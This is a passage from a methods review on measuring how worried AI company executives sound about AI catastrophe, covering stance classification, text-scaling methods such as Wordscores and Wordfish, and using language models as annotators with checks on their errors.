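Peskoff, Wachspress and colleagues (2024), in *GPT Deciphering Fedspeak*, asked GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, to rate the Fed's public statements from 1994 to 2016 on a five-point scale from dovish to hawkish. Its F1 score was only 0.57 against labels from a trained student and an expert. Most errors were off by one category, and GPT-4 chose "neutral" too often. Scoring each sentence and averaging the results strengthened this bias, because 62% of the sentences were neutral. GPT-4 did better when given the whole statement, which is a good reason to classify an executive's complete answer rather than separate sentences.

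Many later studies use a benchmark of 2,379 sentences from Fed minutes, press conferences and speeches that Shah, Paturi and Chava published in 2023. People labelled 48% of them neutral, 27% dovish and 25% hawkish. Yao and colleagues reported a weighted F1 of 0.68 for GPT-4.1 without extra training and 0.74 for their own method, which trains a model to reason through how a policy affects the economy. The improvement came from minutes and speeches. On press conferences, the closest equivalent to an executive's interview, their method scored 0.67 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.69.

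Schlee, Lukassen and Weisser (2026), in *LabelFusion-TS*, set a harder test on the same benchmark by training on sentences up to September 2015 and testing on later ones. A prompted language model scored 64.1%. A system that combined it with a trained text model and six economic data series, such as interest rates and unemployment, scored 70.2%. The economic data help because a vague promise to "act as appropriate" can mean higher rates in one year and lower rates in another. However, a classifier given data showing that rates are rising may label an ambiguous sentence hawkish for that reason alone. Similarly, a classifier of AI risk statements that was also given the speaker's statements from the year before might be more accurate on average, but it would be worse at detecting a change of mind.

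Kanganis and Keith's results are the most sobering, and their material is the most like an interview. They used verbatim transcripts of Fed meetings from 1977 to 2008, in which speakers took a side on monetary policy in fewer than 8% of sentences. Selecting sentences that a model classified with low confidence nearly doubled that share in the sample. Three economics students then labelled 1,044 sentences, and their agreement on stance had an alpha of 0.55. The same selection method is efficient for finding rare warnings from AI executives, but the resulting sample can't be used to measure salience.

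The best language model tested, Claude Opus 4.1, classified stance correctly 61% of the time. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 59%, and with only 159 test sentences the margin of error is about 8 points. GPT-5 scored 47%. The individual students scored 79% to 89%, but their scores are inflated because the correct answer was the majority vote of the same three students. All the models date from August 2025 or earlier, so a researcher should test a current one before assuming it would do as badly.

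Two other projects from 2025 covered far more text. *Words That Unite The World* (Shah, Sukhani and colleagues, 2025) labelled 25,000 sentences from 25 central banks and found that a model trained on all the banks beat one trained on a single bank, which is a reason to train a classifier on all the AI executives' statements together. The best scores it reports are 0.74 for stance and 0.85 for uncertainty, so hedged language was easier to detect than stance. The International Monetary Fund's *From Text to Quantified Insights* (2025) applied a trained model to 74,882 documents from 169 central banks, again labelling stance and sentiment separately.

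Even accurate labels on public statements can miss private disagreement. The Fed releases full transcripts of its meetings after five years, and Peskoff and colleagues compared them with the statements issued at the time. They counted a document as divided if it had at least one hawkish score and at least one dovish score. By that measure, 47% of the statements and 82% of the transcripts showed disagreement. Part of the gap may come from the method, since the transcripts had more scores than the statements (5,691 versus 3,728) and so more chances to include both kinds. AI companies don't publish transcripts of their internal meetings, so researchers can't routinely make the same comparison for their leaders.

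### Choosing a method

The choice of method depends on the claim the researcher wants to make. A dictionary is enough for "Amodei writes about risk more often than Altman", provided that someone has read a sample of the matches. Sentiment scoring suits "Altman has begun to sound gloomier", because that claim is about tone. A claim that an executive accepts, doubts or dismisses the danger needs stance classification, with the proposition stated next to the result. If there are only a few hundred statements, people should label them all. A classifier's errors are justified only when there are too many statements to read.

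## Placing speakers on a scale of concern

Stance labels sort statements into a few categories, but a dozen executives are easier to compare if each has a position on a line from unconcerned to worried. Political scientists call such a position an ideal point and infer it from a person's words or choices. The idea comes from studies of legislatures, in which researchers assume that each member has a favourite policy and votes for whichever proposal is closer to it.

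All scaling methods assume that speakers differ mainly along one dimension, and that something observable changes with a speaker's position on it. In word-based methods, this is how often speakers use each word. In *austin*, a manual for software that runs the two best-known methods, Lowe calls their assumptions "heroic". Two of them are that there is a single dimension and that words occur independently of one another once the speaker's position is fixed.

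A researcher can define the two ends of the scale in advance, as in Wordscores, or interpret a scale that the computer finds, as in Wordfish. Laver and colleagues, who created Wordscores, point out that this interpretation makes the second approach depend on human judgment too.

### Wordscores

Wordscores starts from reference texts whose positions the researcher knows or assumes. It gives each word a score based on which reference texts use it most, then scores a new text by averaging the scores of its words.

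Suppose one reference text is dismissive of AI catastrophe, with a position of −1, and another is worried about it, with a position of +1. The table gives invented counts for the only four words in this example.

| Word | Dismissive text | Worried text | Word score | New text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "danger" | 10 | 40 | +0.6 | 30 |
| "control" | 20 | 30 | +0.2 | 30 |
| "progress" | 30 | 20 | −0.2 | 20 |
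| "customers" | 40 | 10 | −0.6 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | | 100 |

If $F_{wr}$ is the share of reference text *r* made up by word *w*, and $A_r$ is the text's position, then the word's score is

$$S_w = \sum_r P_{wr} A_r, \qquad P_{wr} = \frac{F_{wr}}{\sum_r F_{wr}}$$

Here $P_{wr}$ is the probability that someone who comes across the word is reading text *r*. For "danger", it is 0.8 for the worried text and 0.2 for the dismissive one, so the score is 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6. The new text's score is the average over its words:

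$$S_v = \sum_w F_{wv} S_w = 0.3(0.6) + 0.3(0.2) + 0.2(-0.2) + 0.2(-0.6) = +0.08$$

The standard error is the standard deviation of the text's word scores (0.44 here) divided by the square root of the number of scored words. That gives 0.044, and a 95% margin of ±0.09.

A score of +0.08 looks almost neutral. But if you score the two reference texts in the same way, they come out at only −0.20 and +0.20, because each uses all four words. So the new text is two-fifths of the way from the centre to the worried text. Laver and colleagues correct for this squeezing by stretching the new scores until they are as spread out as the reference positions:

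$$S_v^* = (S_v - \bar{S})\,\frac{SD_{\text{reference}}}{SD_{\text{new}}} + \bar{S}$$

Rescaling is risky with a few speakers who may largely agree. If the only new texts scored +0.08 and +0.06, the formula would move them to +1.07 and −0.93, making two speakers with nearly identical scores look like opposites. The margin of error on each score would also grow to about ±9, so reporting it would at least expose the problem. Laver and colleagues recommend always publishing the raw scores too.

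Finding reference texts for AI executives is harder than calculating the scores. Laver and colleagues insist that researchers be confident of the reference texts' positions. They also advise choosing texts that span the whole scale, contain as many different words as possible and come from the same context as the new texts. They found that manifestos and parliamentary speeches have very different vocabularies, so one shouldn't serve as the reference for the other. The British manifestos they used were 10,000 to 30,000 words long, while an executive's answer about risk may be only 50 words.

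Using Amodei's essays as the worried reference and Zuckerberg's as the dismissive one would measure how much everyone else writes like Amodei or Zuckerberg, rather than how worried they are. An executive who discussed biology a lot, as Amodei does, would move towards the worried end. The standard error wouldn't reflect this shift, because it covers only the scatter of word scores and takes the reference texts as given.

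For a no-confidence debate, Laver and colleagues used the government leader's speech as the reference text for one end of the scale and the opposition leader's speech for the other. The closest equivalent for AI might be a formal debate about whether AI is dangerous. Speeches from each side could serve as reference texts for interviews, but probably not for essays or earnings calls.

### Wordfish

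Slapin and Proksch (2008), in *A Scaling Model for Estimating Time‐Series Party Positions from Texts*, removed the need for reference texts. Their method, Wordfish, treats the number of times speaker *i* uses word *j* as a random draw from a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts, with an average of $\lambda_{ij}$:

$$\log \lambda_{ij} = \alpha_i + \psi_j + \beta_j \theta_i$$

- $\alpha_i$ allows for how much the speaker says. Doubling the length of a text raises it by 0.69, the logarithm of 2.
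- $\psi_j$ allows for how common the word is. It is high for "the" and low for "catastrophe".
- $\beta_j$ is how strongly use of the word changes with position. It is near zero for "the".
- $\theta_i$ is the speaker's position, which is what the researcher wants.

Suppose "catastrophe" has a β of 1 and a speaker in the middle of the line, at θ = 0, would use it twice in a text. A speaker at θ = +1 would then use it about 5.4 times in a text of the same length, and one at θ = −1 about 0.7 times.

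The computer has only the counts, so it estimates the word values from provisional positions, re-estimates the positions from those word values, and repeats until the estimates barely change. The counts don't determine the units or the direction of the line, so researchers usually set the average position to 0 and the standard deviation to 1, and specify which of two texts belongs further to the right. Scaling each year separately would therefore hide a change that all the executives shared, because the average would be 0 every year even if they all became more worried.

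A dozen speakers provide very little data for Wordfish. If they use 2,000 different words, the model estimates two values for each word from only 12 counts. An unusual vocabulary alone can put a speaker at one end of the scale. By comparison, *Computers, coders, and voters* (Hjorth, Klemmensen and colleagues) used 254 party positions from 33 elections to compare Wordscores with Wordfish. *Wordkrill* (Riesch, 2025) extends Wordfish to several dimensions, which adds more values to estimate. The largest difference between texts may also come from something unrelated to opinion, such as dialect.

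With AI executives, that largest difference could easily be the venue. Suppose two leaders are equally worried, but one is known from essays and the other from earnings calls. If the first writes "humanity" 30 times and "revenue" once, and the second says "humanity" twice and "revenue" 40 times, Wordfish would place them far apart. Even within one venue, the line might separate people who talk like researchers ("experiment", "protein") from people who talk like salespeople ("customers", "platform"). Hassabis and Amodei are both scientists and both worried, so such a line would look like a plausible scale of concern to anyone who hadn't checked which words defined it.

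Dates can cause the same problem. When political scientists scaled whole German manifestos from 1969 to 2005, changes in the political agenda dominated the results. According to Nanni et al. (2022), researchers have interpreted scaled positions as left-right ideology in some studies and as attitudes to European integration in others, depending on the data and context.

Two checks catch most of these mistakes. The first is to see whether the words with the largest positive and negative β concern catastrophe. The second is to enter each speaker's interviews and essays as separate texts. If Hassabis's essay is further from his own interviews than from Amodei's essays, the scale is probably measuring venue.

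Another option is to scale the codebook's labels instead of the words. Däubler and Benoit applied a variant of Wordfish to the Manifesto Project's category counts. For AI risk, the counts could record how often each speaker calls catastrophe possible, rejects that possibility or attaches a condition. The word "revenue" would then have no influence on the scale, and a coder would already have interpreted phrases such as "not at all worried". A dozen speakers would still be very few, but the model would estimate parameters for perhaps 20 categories instead of 2,000 words.

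### Comparing two at a time

Language models allow a different approach, because they can judge which of two items lies further along a line that the researcher describes in words. The Bradley-Terry model turns many such judgments into positions. If items *i* and *j* have positions $z_i$ and $z_j$, the probability that *i* wins the comparison is

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_i} + e^{z_j}}$$

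If passage A seems more worried than passage B in 15 of 20 comparisons, the estimated gap between them is log(15/5) = 1.1.

Wu, Nagler and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Latent Positions*, gave GPT-3.5 the names, parties and states of two US senators and asked which was more conservative. They ran all 5,151 possible pairs three times, and the three resulting scales correlated with one another at 0.997 or higher. The scores correlated at 0.967 with positions that political scientists had estimated from the senators' votes. Much of that agreement came from telling Democrats from Republicans, as the correlation was lower within each party, at 0.838 among Democrats and 0.649 among Republicans.

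The model's answers ranked Mitch McConnell as the second most conservative senator, while his votes ranked him 38th. Wu and colleagues think that senators' public stances on Donald Trump explain many such gaps. The model's scores also correlated at 0.941 with political activists' perceptions of senators, and predicted them better than the voting record did. *Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys* (2025) therefore classes methods that ask about politicians by name as closer to measures of perception than of behaviour.

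A study of what executives say shouldn't use names in this way. Asking a model whether Amodei is more worried than Zuckerberg would mostly measure their reputations, and it couldn't show whether either had changed since last year. The positions would also be hard to estimate. Twelve names make only 66 pairs, and if the model always answered consistently, the top name would win all 11 of its comparisons and have no finite position on the scale. Adding a penalty can keep the estimates finite, but the gaps between speakers would then depend on the penalty.

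Comparing masked passages avoids the first problem and usually eases the second, since similar passages may each win some of the comparisons between them. The researcher can then average each speaker's passages. Six hundred passages form 179,700 possible pairs, but researchers have used numbers similar to about 20 comparisons per passage in human studies, which would be 6,000 in all. At 30 seconds each, people could do these in 50 hours without any model.

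### Asking and averaging

The simplest method is to ask a model for a number. In *Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging*, Le Mens and Gallego (2023) had models place a tweet or a sentence between 0 ("Extremely left") and 100 ("Extremely right"), or return "NA" if it had no political content. They then averaged the numeric answers to get the position of a politician or a document.

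They ran four tests:

- 899 tweets by members of Congress, all posted after GPT-4's training data ended, compared with ratings from about 20 people per tweet
- US senators, each represented by 100 tweets, compared with their voting records
- 18 British manifestos, compared with experts' sentence-by-sentence coding
- 36 speeches from a European Parliament debate on subsidies, in ten languages, compared with ratings of their translations

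The best models' correlations with these benchmarks exceeded 0.90. On single tweets, these models were about as accurate as the average rating from four or more people. Scoring the tweets with GPT-4 cost $1.50, while the human ratings cost £1,626. Splitting manifestos into sentences worked better than submitting them whole, but scoring all the senators' tweets together instead of separately made no significant difference.

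This method suits executives better than the earlier ones because it works on short texts, needs no reference speakers and scores what a person said instead of who they are. A prompt for AI risk could define 0 as "rules out catastrophe" and 100 as "treats catastrophe as grave and likely", with "NA" for passages on other subjects. The average score then measures position, and the share of passages that receive a score measures salience.

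An average can also hide how much a speaker's statements vary. A speaker who scores 90 in half of the passages and 10 in the other half averages 50, the same as someone whose carefully hedged statements all score 50. Altman has made both alarming and reassuring statements, so the spread of his scores may be more interesting than their average.

Le Mens and Gallego warn against applying the method to a new subject without testing it there. Left and right are among the most written-about ideas in politics, and a model's training data contains far fewer examples of people arguing about where a statement falls on a scale of concern about AI.

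### Recent tests of the methods

*Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) compared direct scoring with paired comparisons on three sets of texts that people had already compared in pairs. When the models were asked for a score from 1 to 9, their answers clustered on a few numbers. Llama-3.3-70B, for instance, gave most campaign adverts a 1 or an 8.

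A partial remedy is to use the model's probabilities for all nine numbers instead of its top choice. If it gives 6 a probability of 0.5, 7 a probability of 0.3 and 8 a probability of 0.2, the weighted score is 6.7 instead of 6. In paired comparisons, models can favour whichever text comes first, so Licht and colleagues reversed the order of the texts, swapped their labels and averaged the results from the four versions.

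The table shows rank correlations with positions estimated from the human comparisons. The first two columns of results are both for Qwen-2.5-72B, given five examples. The last is for a much smaller model, DeBERTa-v3-large, after training on 2,000 human comparisons.

| Texts and what people judged | Weighted direct scores | Paired comparisons | Small trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 334 survey answers, fear about immigration | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
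| 935 campaign adverts, negativity | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| 3,499 statements in Congress, grandstanding | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.73 |

Comparing texts in pairs did not make these models more reliable than scoring each text directly, though it usually does for people. Direct scoring also takes much less computation, since the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of texts. The results were weakest for grandstanding, which is probably the closest of the three concepts to AI risk because judging it means working out what a speaker is using a statement to do. Weighted scoring needs token probabilities, and developers of closed models reveal few or none, so it may be impossible with models from the companies whose executives are being studied.

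Scores can also be badly spaced despite a good rank correlation. Without any examples, Qwen-2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B ranked the adverts about equally well, with correlations of 0.91 and 0.89, but Llama's typical error was more than twice as large (0.29 against 0.13). A researcher could use either model to find out which executives are more worried, but would need Qwen's smaller errors to say that Altman moved twice as far as Hassabis.

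Golub and Padó trained models on 1,005 labelled manifestos from 2000 to 2018 and tested them on 147 from 2019 to 2023. Labelling each sentence and adding up the labels gave a rank correlation of 0.88 with the official left-right scores. Predicting scores for long chunks of text gave up to 0.84. A small language model, Olmo 3, reached 0.67 with a simple prompt and no training on the labelled manifestos.

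They also found that predicting economic and cultural positions together didn't improve accuracy, although they had expected it to because the two correlate at 0.48. A researcher studying executives can therefore score likelihood and severity separately without expecting to lose accuracy. Chunk size made little difference to the ranking, but chunks of 20 to 100 sentences worked best overall, which is closer to a full interview answer than to a single sentence.

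Golub and Padó's best sentence classifier also reached an F1 of 0.66 against the stored labels, the same score two trained coders had reached against each other in an earlier study. They suggest that the coders' inconsistency may limit further gains. For AI risk, improving the codebook may therefore be more useful than finding a better algorithm.

The largest comparison so far is by Parschan (2026), in *Making Political Text Scaling Comparable*, which covers 17 scaling methods on manifestos, speeches and tweets from Germany and the United States. Of 5,537 attempted runs with different settings, 4,565 succeeded, producing about 4.25 million estimates. For each method, Parschan calculated how much of the variation left after accounting for party, country and type of text came from the settings:

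$$\rho = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}$$

Here $\tau^2$ is the variance between settings and $\sigma^2$ is the remaining variance. The share was below 0.10 for 13 of the 17 methods, including Wordfish (0.00), paired comparison by name (0.08) and ask-and-average (0.09). It was also 0.00 for Wordscores, but with an interval from 0.00 to 0.74 because a few runs were very unstable.

This is less reassuring than it sounds, because ρ detects only changes that move every party in the same direction. Suppose one setting gives three speakers scores of +1, 0 and −1, and another gives them −1, 0 and +1. The ranking reverses but the average stays the same, so ρ would be zero. Parschan acknowledges this limit and checked for reversals separately. About 19% of the Wordfish runs came out backwards, compared with 7% for ask-and-average and none for paired comparison.

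One method builds its scale from a short list of seed words. In one case, it placed the radical-right Alternative for Germany on the far right when the seeds were the German words for "left" and "right", but on the far left when it used another published word list on the same texts. Where settings did matter, most of the effect came from a few choices, such as the seed words, the underlying model and the number of topics. A study of executives should vary the definition of "concern" and the model, and report whether the order of speakers changes. It should also use two texts by outsiders, one plainly alarmed and one plainly dismissive, to set which end of the scale means more concern.

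### One line or several

A single scale makes sense if its parts are strongly correlated. Suppose a researcher scores each speaker on how likely and how severe the speaker says a catastrophe would be, then standardizes both measures. If their correlation is *r*, a single scale can capture (1 + *r*)/2 of the variation, which is 90% when *r* is 0.8 but only 60% when *r* is 0.2. With 12 speakers, however, an observed correlation of 0.8 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.42 to 0.94, so the data would not settle whether a single scale is adequate.

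The scale should also pass some practical tests. A reader should find that its extreme passages are about catastrophe. Speakers should rank in roughly the same order in interviews as in essays, and under different reasonable prompts. If the scale fails any of these tests, separate indicators are better.

Separate indicators are also better when the parts of concern have different consequences. One leader may think extinction is possible but very unlikely, and another may expect serious but limited harm within two years. Both could score 50 on a single scale, although they would want different policies. Views on policy need their own measure in any case, as they do in stance classification.

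For a dozen executives, the most defensible choice is usually a small set of coded indicators, with a scale added only to compare how worried they sound. That scale can be the log-ratio of warnings to reassurances or ask-and-average scores on masked passages. Wordscores and Wordfish are better for checking how the executives' vocabularies differ.

### Showing uncertainty for a dozen speakers

Margins of error on a scale are often too narrow because statements from the same interview resemble one another. Suppose a speaker has 60 statements, ten from each of six interviews, with a standard deviation of 1. Treating them as independent gives a margin of ±0.25. If statements within an interview correlate at 0.3, the 60 are worth only

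$$\frac{60}{1 + (10 - 1) \times 0.3} \approx 16$$

independent statements, and the margin is ±0.49. The usual way to allow for this is the bootstrap. The computer draws six interviews at random from the six, with repeats allowed, recalculates the score, and does this a thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. The draws should take whole interviews or essays, never single sentences.

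A chart with one row per speaker can show the score as a dot and its interval as a bar. Smaller marks on the same row can show scores from other models or prompts, so that readers don't mistake a narrow bar for agreement between methods.

Readers will look for a ranking, so the chart should also give each speaker's range of ranks across the bootstrap draws, such as "3rd to 8th". Twelve speakers make 66 pairs. Even if all twelve speakers held the same view, about three pairs would differ at the usual 5% level by chance, so the researcher should choose the few comparisons that matter before looking at the scores. The bootstrap is unreliable for a speaker with only two or three interviews, so it is better to leave out the bar and plot the score of each interview.

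## Using language models as coders

Recent language models label political texts about as consistently as trained people do. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared how 13 models, three doctoral students and 165 online workers labeled texts using the codebooks of 14 political science papers. The newer models agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with one another, and most disagreements were over texts that the students had also disagreed about. The online workers agreed with the students much less often.

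This is encouraging for anyone with several thousand statements to label. But a model that agrees well with human coders on average can still get a comparison between two speakers wrong, so the researcher has to measure and correct for its errors.

### From codebook to labels

The researcher first turns the codebook into a prompt. People work best from concise guidelines and can ask when a rule is unclear. A model has only the text it receives, so Cheng and colleagues recommend giving it long, detailed instructions that anticipate difficult cases. Part of a prompt for AI risk might read:

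> Read the interviewer's question and the speaker's whole answer. Decide how likely the speaker considers an AI catastrophe that kills many people or ends civilization. Answer "rules it out", "unlikely", "possible", "more likely than not" or "not stated". If the speaker only reports somebody else's view, answer "not stated". Copy, word for word, the claim that supports your answer, including every "if", "may" and "I think".

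With structured output, software forces the model to choose one of the listed answers. Without it, the model might write "possible" in one reply and "there's a real possibility" in another, and somebody would have to convert both into the same label.

A simple program can confirm that the copied words appear in the passage, but an exact quotation can still mislead. For example, a model could correctly copy Amodei's "we're doomed" from Davos and still attribute to him the view he was rejecting. The prompt therefore requires the whole claim with its qualifiers.

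First drafts of prompts often fail. Fang and colleagues had a model score how specific students' study goals were, from 0 to 2, and compared its scores with experts' scores on ten conversations. Agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.22 because the model scored seven of the ten one point too high. In one explanation, it credited a goal for being measurable and actionable, which the experts' rubric treated as separate from specificity. After several revisions of the prompt, alpha reached 0.89. A prompt about AI risk could fail in a similar way if the model counted a gloomy tone as concern.

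Revising a prompt until it matches a set of hand-coded statements makes the model look more accurate than it is. If ten prompts are all 80% accurate and a researcher tests each on 100 statements, the best of the ten would score about 86% by luck, assuming their errors are independent. Fang and colleagues therefore divide the hand-coded statements into three parts. With 300 statements, a researcher would use 30 to 60 to revise the prompt, 120 to 180 to choose among the finished versions, and 60 to 90 only once, for the final check.

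The researcher should also record the exact version of the model, since developers update and retire models, sometimes without notice. Cheng and colleagues suggest testing a backup model with open weights, which anyone can download and keep. In their nine tasks from management research, whenever a closed model performed best, a statistical test found no difference between it and at least one open model. They consider 100 to 200 documents typically enough for such checks, but a sample that small could miss a gap of a few percentage points. Anyone who switches to the backup should therefore check its coding against the gold sample again.

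Even the same version can give different answers on different runs. A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of the next token. The model divides each token's score by the temperature before converting the scores into probabilities. With the same invented scores as before (2, 1 and 0 for "accepts", "unclear" and "rejects"), lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the probability of "accepts" from 67% to 87%. At 0 the model should choose "accepts" every time, though small differences between servers can still change an answer. A temperature of 0 makes the labels easier to reproduce but hides how close a decision was. Running each statement five times at a higher temperature reveals the close decisions, which the researcher can send to human coders.

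The last step before coding the full corpus is to compare the model's labels with the unused part of the gold sample. Fang and colleagues advise setting the required level of agreement beforehand, based on what the study needs. If human coders reach an alpha of only 0.6 on a field, the researcher shouldn't expect much more from a model.

### What podcast guests said about AI risk

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) is the closest study to a model-coded dataset of AI leaders' views on risk. It analyses episodes 1 to 493 of the Lex Fridman podcast, from April 2018 to March 2026, except for two that were unavailable. Fridman typically interviews researchers, executives and other guests for two to three hours.

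Two worker models, one from DeepSeek and one from Anthropic's Claude family, did each task independently. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then compared their answers with the source material and made the final decision, even when the guest was OpenAI's chief executive. The models first summarized what each guest had said about AI's risks and effects. They then extracted the guest's conclusions and supporting premises from each summary, and sorted the premises into facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and value judgments. Finally, they gave each conclusion up to three topics and labelled it optimistic, neutral or pessimistic on each.

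The coding produced 1,943 conclusions from 364 guest appearances. Of the 209 about existential risk, the models labelled 87 optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. Labelling each topic separately preserved some distinctions that a single label would have lost. For example, the robotics researcher Sergey Levine said that today's risks come from unreliable systems and human misuse rather than from systems that are too capable. The models labelled this conclusion optimistic about existential risk but pessimistic about reliability.

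Koçak and colleagues then looked for the source of the disagreement by comparing 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about existential risk, each pair from two different speakers. The models classified 82% of the pairs as incompatible. About 40% of the underlying disagreements were over causes, 26% over forecasts, 19% over current facts, and 11% over values. LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for instance, both consider human extinction unacceptable but disagree about whether AI will advance gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether well-behaved AI systems could contain rogue ones.

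For 76% of the conclusions, the models inferred at least one premise in the argument that the guest never stated. This is a reasonable way to reconstruct an argument, but it would break a codebook rule against inferring anything beyond what the speaker states. No quotation can support an unstated premise, so a study of executives' expressed positions should leave these premises out.

To check the models' work, two doctoral students extracted the arguments from 30 randomly chosen summaries themselves and then reviewed the models' versions. Both accepted 196 of 200 chains of reasoning without reservation, and the reservations about the other four were minor. Neither student found any invented content.

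The students worked from model-written summaries rather than the transcripts, so they could not have noticed if a summary had turned "there may be a risk" into "there is a risk". They also didn't check the topics or the optimistic and pessimistic labels, so the split of 87 to 106 depends entirely on the models' judgment. The students saw the models' answers before judging them, which makes agreement more likely than if they had labelled the text without seeing those answers and then compared labels.

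The students had reviewed the same 30 summaries in an earlier round, when at least one of them was only partly satisfied with 11 of 109 chains. Koçak and colleagues revised their prompts repeatedly while developing the method, so a fresh sample would have been a fairer test of the final version. In the later round, the same summaries produced 200 chains instead of 109. Counts such as 1,943 conclusions therefore depend partly on how finely the models divide an argument. When coding executives' statements, it is safer to fix the coding units first and then use a model to label them.

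Koçak and colleagues also report that, on existential risk, all three models agreed in 86% of pairs on whether the two conclusions conflicted. The two worker models traced a conflict to exactly the same premises only 60% of the time. These figures help identify unstable steps, but the models can agree on a wrong answer.

### What companies said about AI risk

*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) includes a better test of the model's labels. The study examined whether 200 of the world's largest listed companies publicly acknowledged any of 24 AI risks. A keyword search of their annual reports, policies and other documents found 7,085 passages. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 first classified each passage by whether it acknowledged a risk. It then labelled which risks were acknowledged and gave a supporting quotation for each.

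People independently coded a random sample of 500 passages. On whether a passage acknowledged any risk, kappa ranged from 0.64 to 0.88 between the model and each person, and from 0.43 to 0.72 between pairs of people. To compare lists of specific risks, Saeri and colleagues used Jaccard similarity, which is the number of risks on both lists divided by the number on either. It averaged 0.51 to 0.76 between the model and each person, and 0.48 to 0.64 between pairs of people. The model therefore agreed with people at least as well as they agreed with one another, though some pairs of people agreed poorly.

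Saeri and colleagues used a model's labels, but a person reviewed the evidence for every company and every risk before deciding whether the company had acknowledged it. They found that developers of general-purpose AI acknowledged discrimination more often (85%) than misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend (15%). The sample leaves out unlisted developers and most interviews, so it provides little evidence about the executives of the leading AI companies. A study of executives could still use the same design, with a model finding and quoting the evidence and a person making the final decision.

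### How much the model and prompt matter

Two researchers who use different models or word their prompts differently can reach opposite conclusions from the same texts. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger et al., 2025) measured how often this happens by repeating 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models and at least five prompts per task. The paper then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones, and compared each conclusion with the one based on human labels.

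Labels from GPT-4o, the best model in the test, produced a statistically significant difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it in 32% of cases and reversed its direction in another 4%. Baumann and colleagues average the error rates for the two kinds of case, which gives an overall rate of (26 + 32 + 4)/2 = 31%. The smallest models had an overall rate of about 50%, barely better than the 53% from random labels.

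A careful researcher could make these errors by accident, and a dishonest one could choose whichever model and prompt gave the desired answer. For 94% of the hypotheses where no difference existed, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a false difference. For 68% of the real differences, at least one combination reversed the direction. Even when the choice was limited to the seven best models, a false difference could be produced 70% of the time.

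The models in this test date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably make fewer mistakes. But Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which the human coders disagreed, so their tasks may have been easier than labelling hedged statements about catastrophe. Some of the reversals also occurred because small differences in labelling can move a result across the significance threshold. Error rates approached 70% for results close to the threshold, where a second team of human coders might also have reached a different conclusion.

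Even when GPT-4o correctly found a difference and its direction, its estimate of the size was off by about 40% on average. A finding that Altman had come to express less worry would therefore be more reliable than a finding that he expressed half as much.

Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, found that changes in the wording of a prompt, the context or the choice of model could shift results by 12 to 85 percentage points. They trace such variation to five sources:

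- **The definition.** If the prompt defines concern vaguely, the model may label surface features such as fluent or promotional language instead.
- **The presentation.** The order of the answer options can affect the choice, and models tend to overlook material in the middle of a long text. A three-hour interview should therefore go in one answer at a time, with its question.
- **The model.** Different models have different preferences among the labels.
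- **The extraction of the label.** Software may misread a free-form reply.
- **The combination of outputs.** A majority vote and an average can give different results from the same set of replies.

Baumann and colleagues, by contrast, attribute less than 1% of the explained variation in errors to prompt style. The two results are compatible because this analysis explained only 15% of the total variation and held label accuracy constant, which excluded any effect a prompt has by making the labels more accurate.

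Camuffo and colleagues recommend repeating the coding with several prompts, several runs of each prompt and several models. Three prompts, two models and five runs would give 30 labels per statement. Runs of the same prompt on the same model share the model's systematic errors, so five runs provide less evidence than five independent coders. The researcher should report each speaker's score under all six combinations of prompt and model, not just the average. If Amodei ranks above Hassabis in three combinations and below him in the other three, the study hasn't established which of them is more worried.

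Writing down the models and prompts in advance prevents a researcher from choosing a convenient combination later. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes a stricter version, in which researchers register their analysis before the next model is released and then run it on that model, so they can't have tried it out first. In the paper's own preregistered test, six of the seven setups that had produced misleading results on an earlier model did not do so on the new one. The new model will still make errors of its own, so the researcher also needs a gold sample.

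### Errors that differ between speakers

Suppose that a share *p* of a speaker's statements express concern. The model wrongly marks a share *f* of the other statements as concerned, and misses a share *g* of the concerned ones. The share it reports is

$$\hat{p} = p(1-g) + (1-p)f$$

If the model's error rates *f* and *g* are the same for two speakers, the measured gap between them equals the true gap times 1 − *f* − *g*. With *f* at 0.05 and *g* at 0.20, a true gap of 20 percentage points is measured as 15, which understates the difference but keeps the speakers in the correct order.

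Errors that vary with the speaker can create a difference between speakers where none exists. In an invented example, two speakers each make 1,000 statements, 300 of which express concern. A model labels 95% of each speaker's statements correctly. Its 50 errors for speaker A are all unconcerned statements labeled as concerned, and its 50 errors for speaker B are all concerned statements labeled as unconcerned. The measured share of concerned statements is then 35% for A and 25% for B, although the true share is 30% for both. Camuffo and colleagues warn that even 95% accuracy doesn't protect a comparison if the errors are related to what the researcher is comparing.

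Executives' habits of speech make such errors likely. A model might miss the warnings of a speaker who jokes or understates, and count every technical discussion of safety by another speaker as a warning. Coding more statements wouldn't help, because the same errors would recur. A single accuracy figure wouldn't reveal the problem either, since it is 95% for both speakers. The researcher has to compare the model's labels with people's labels for each speaker separately.

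### Correcting the model's count

A method called design-based supervised learning uses a gold sample to remove the model's average error. It works like the correction for adjudicated labels, with the model in place of the two coders and people in place of the adjudicator. For each statement *i*, the corrected value is

$$\tilde{Y}_i = \hat{Y}_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}(Y_i - \hat{Y}_i)$$

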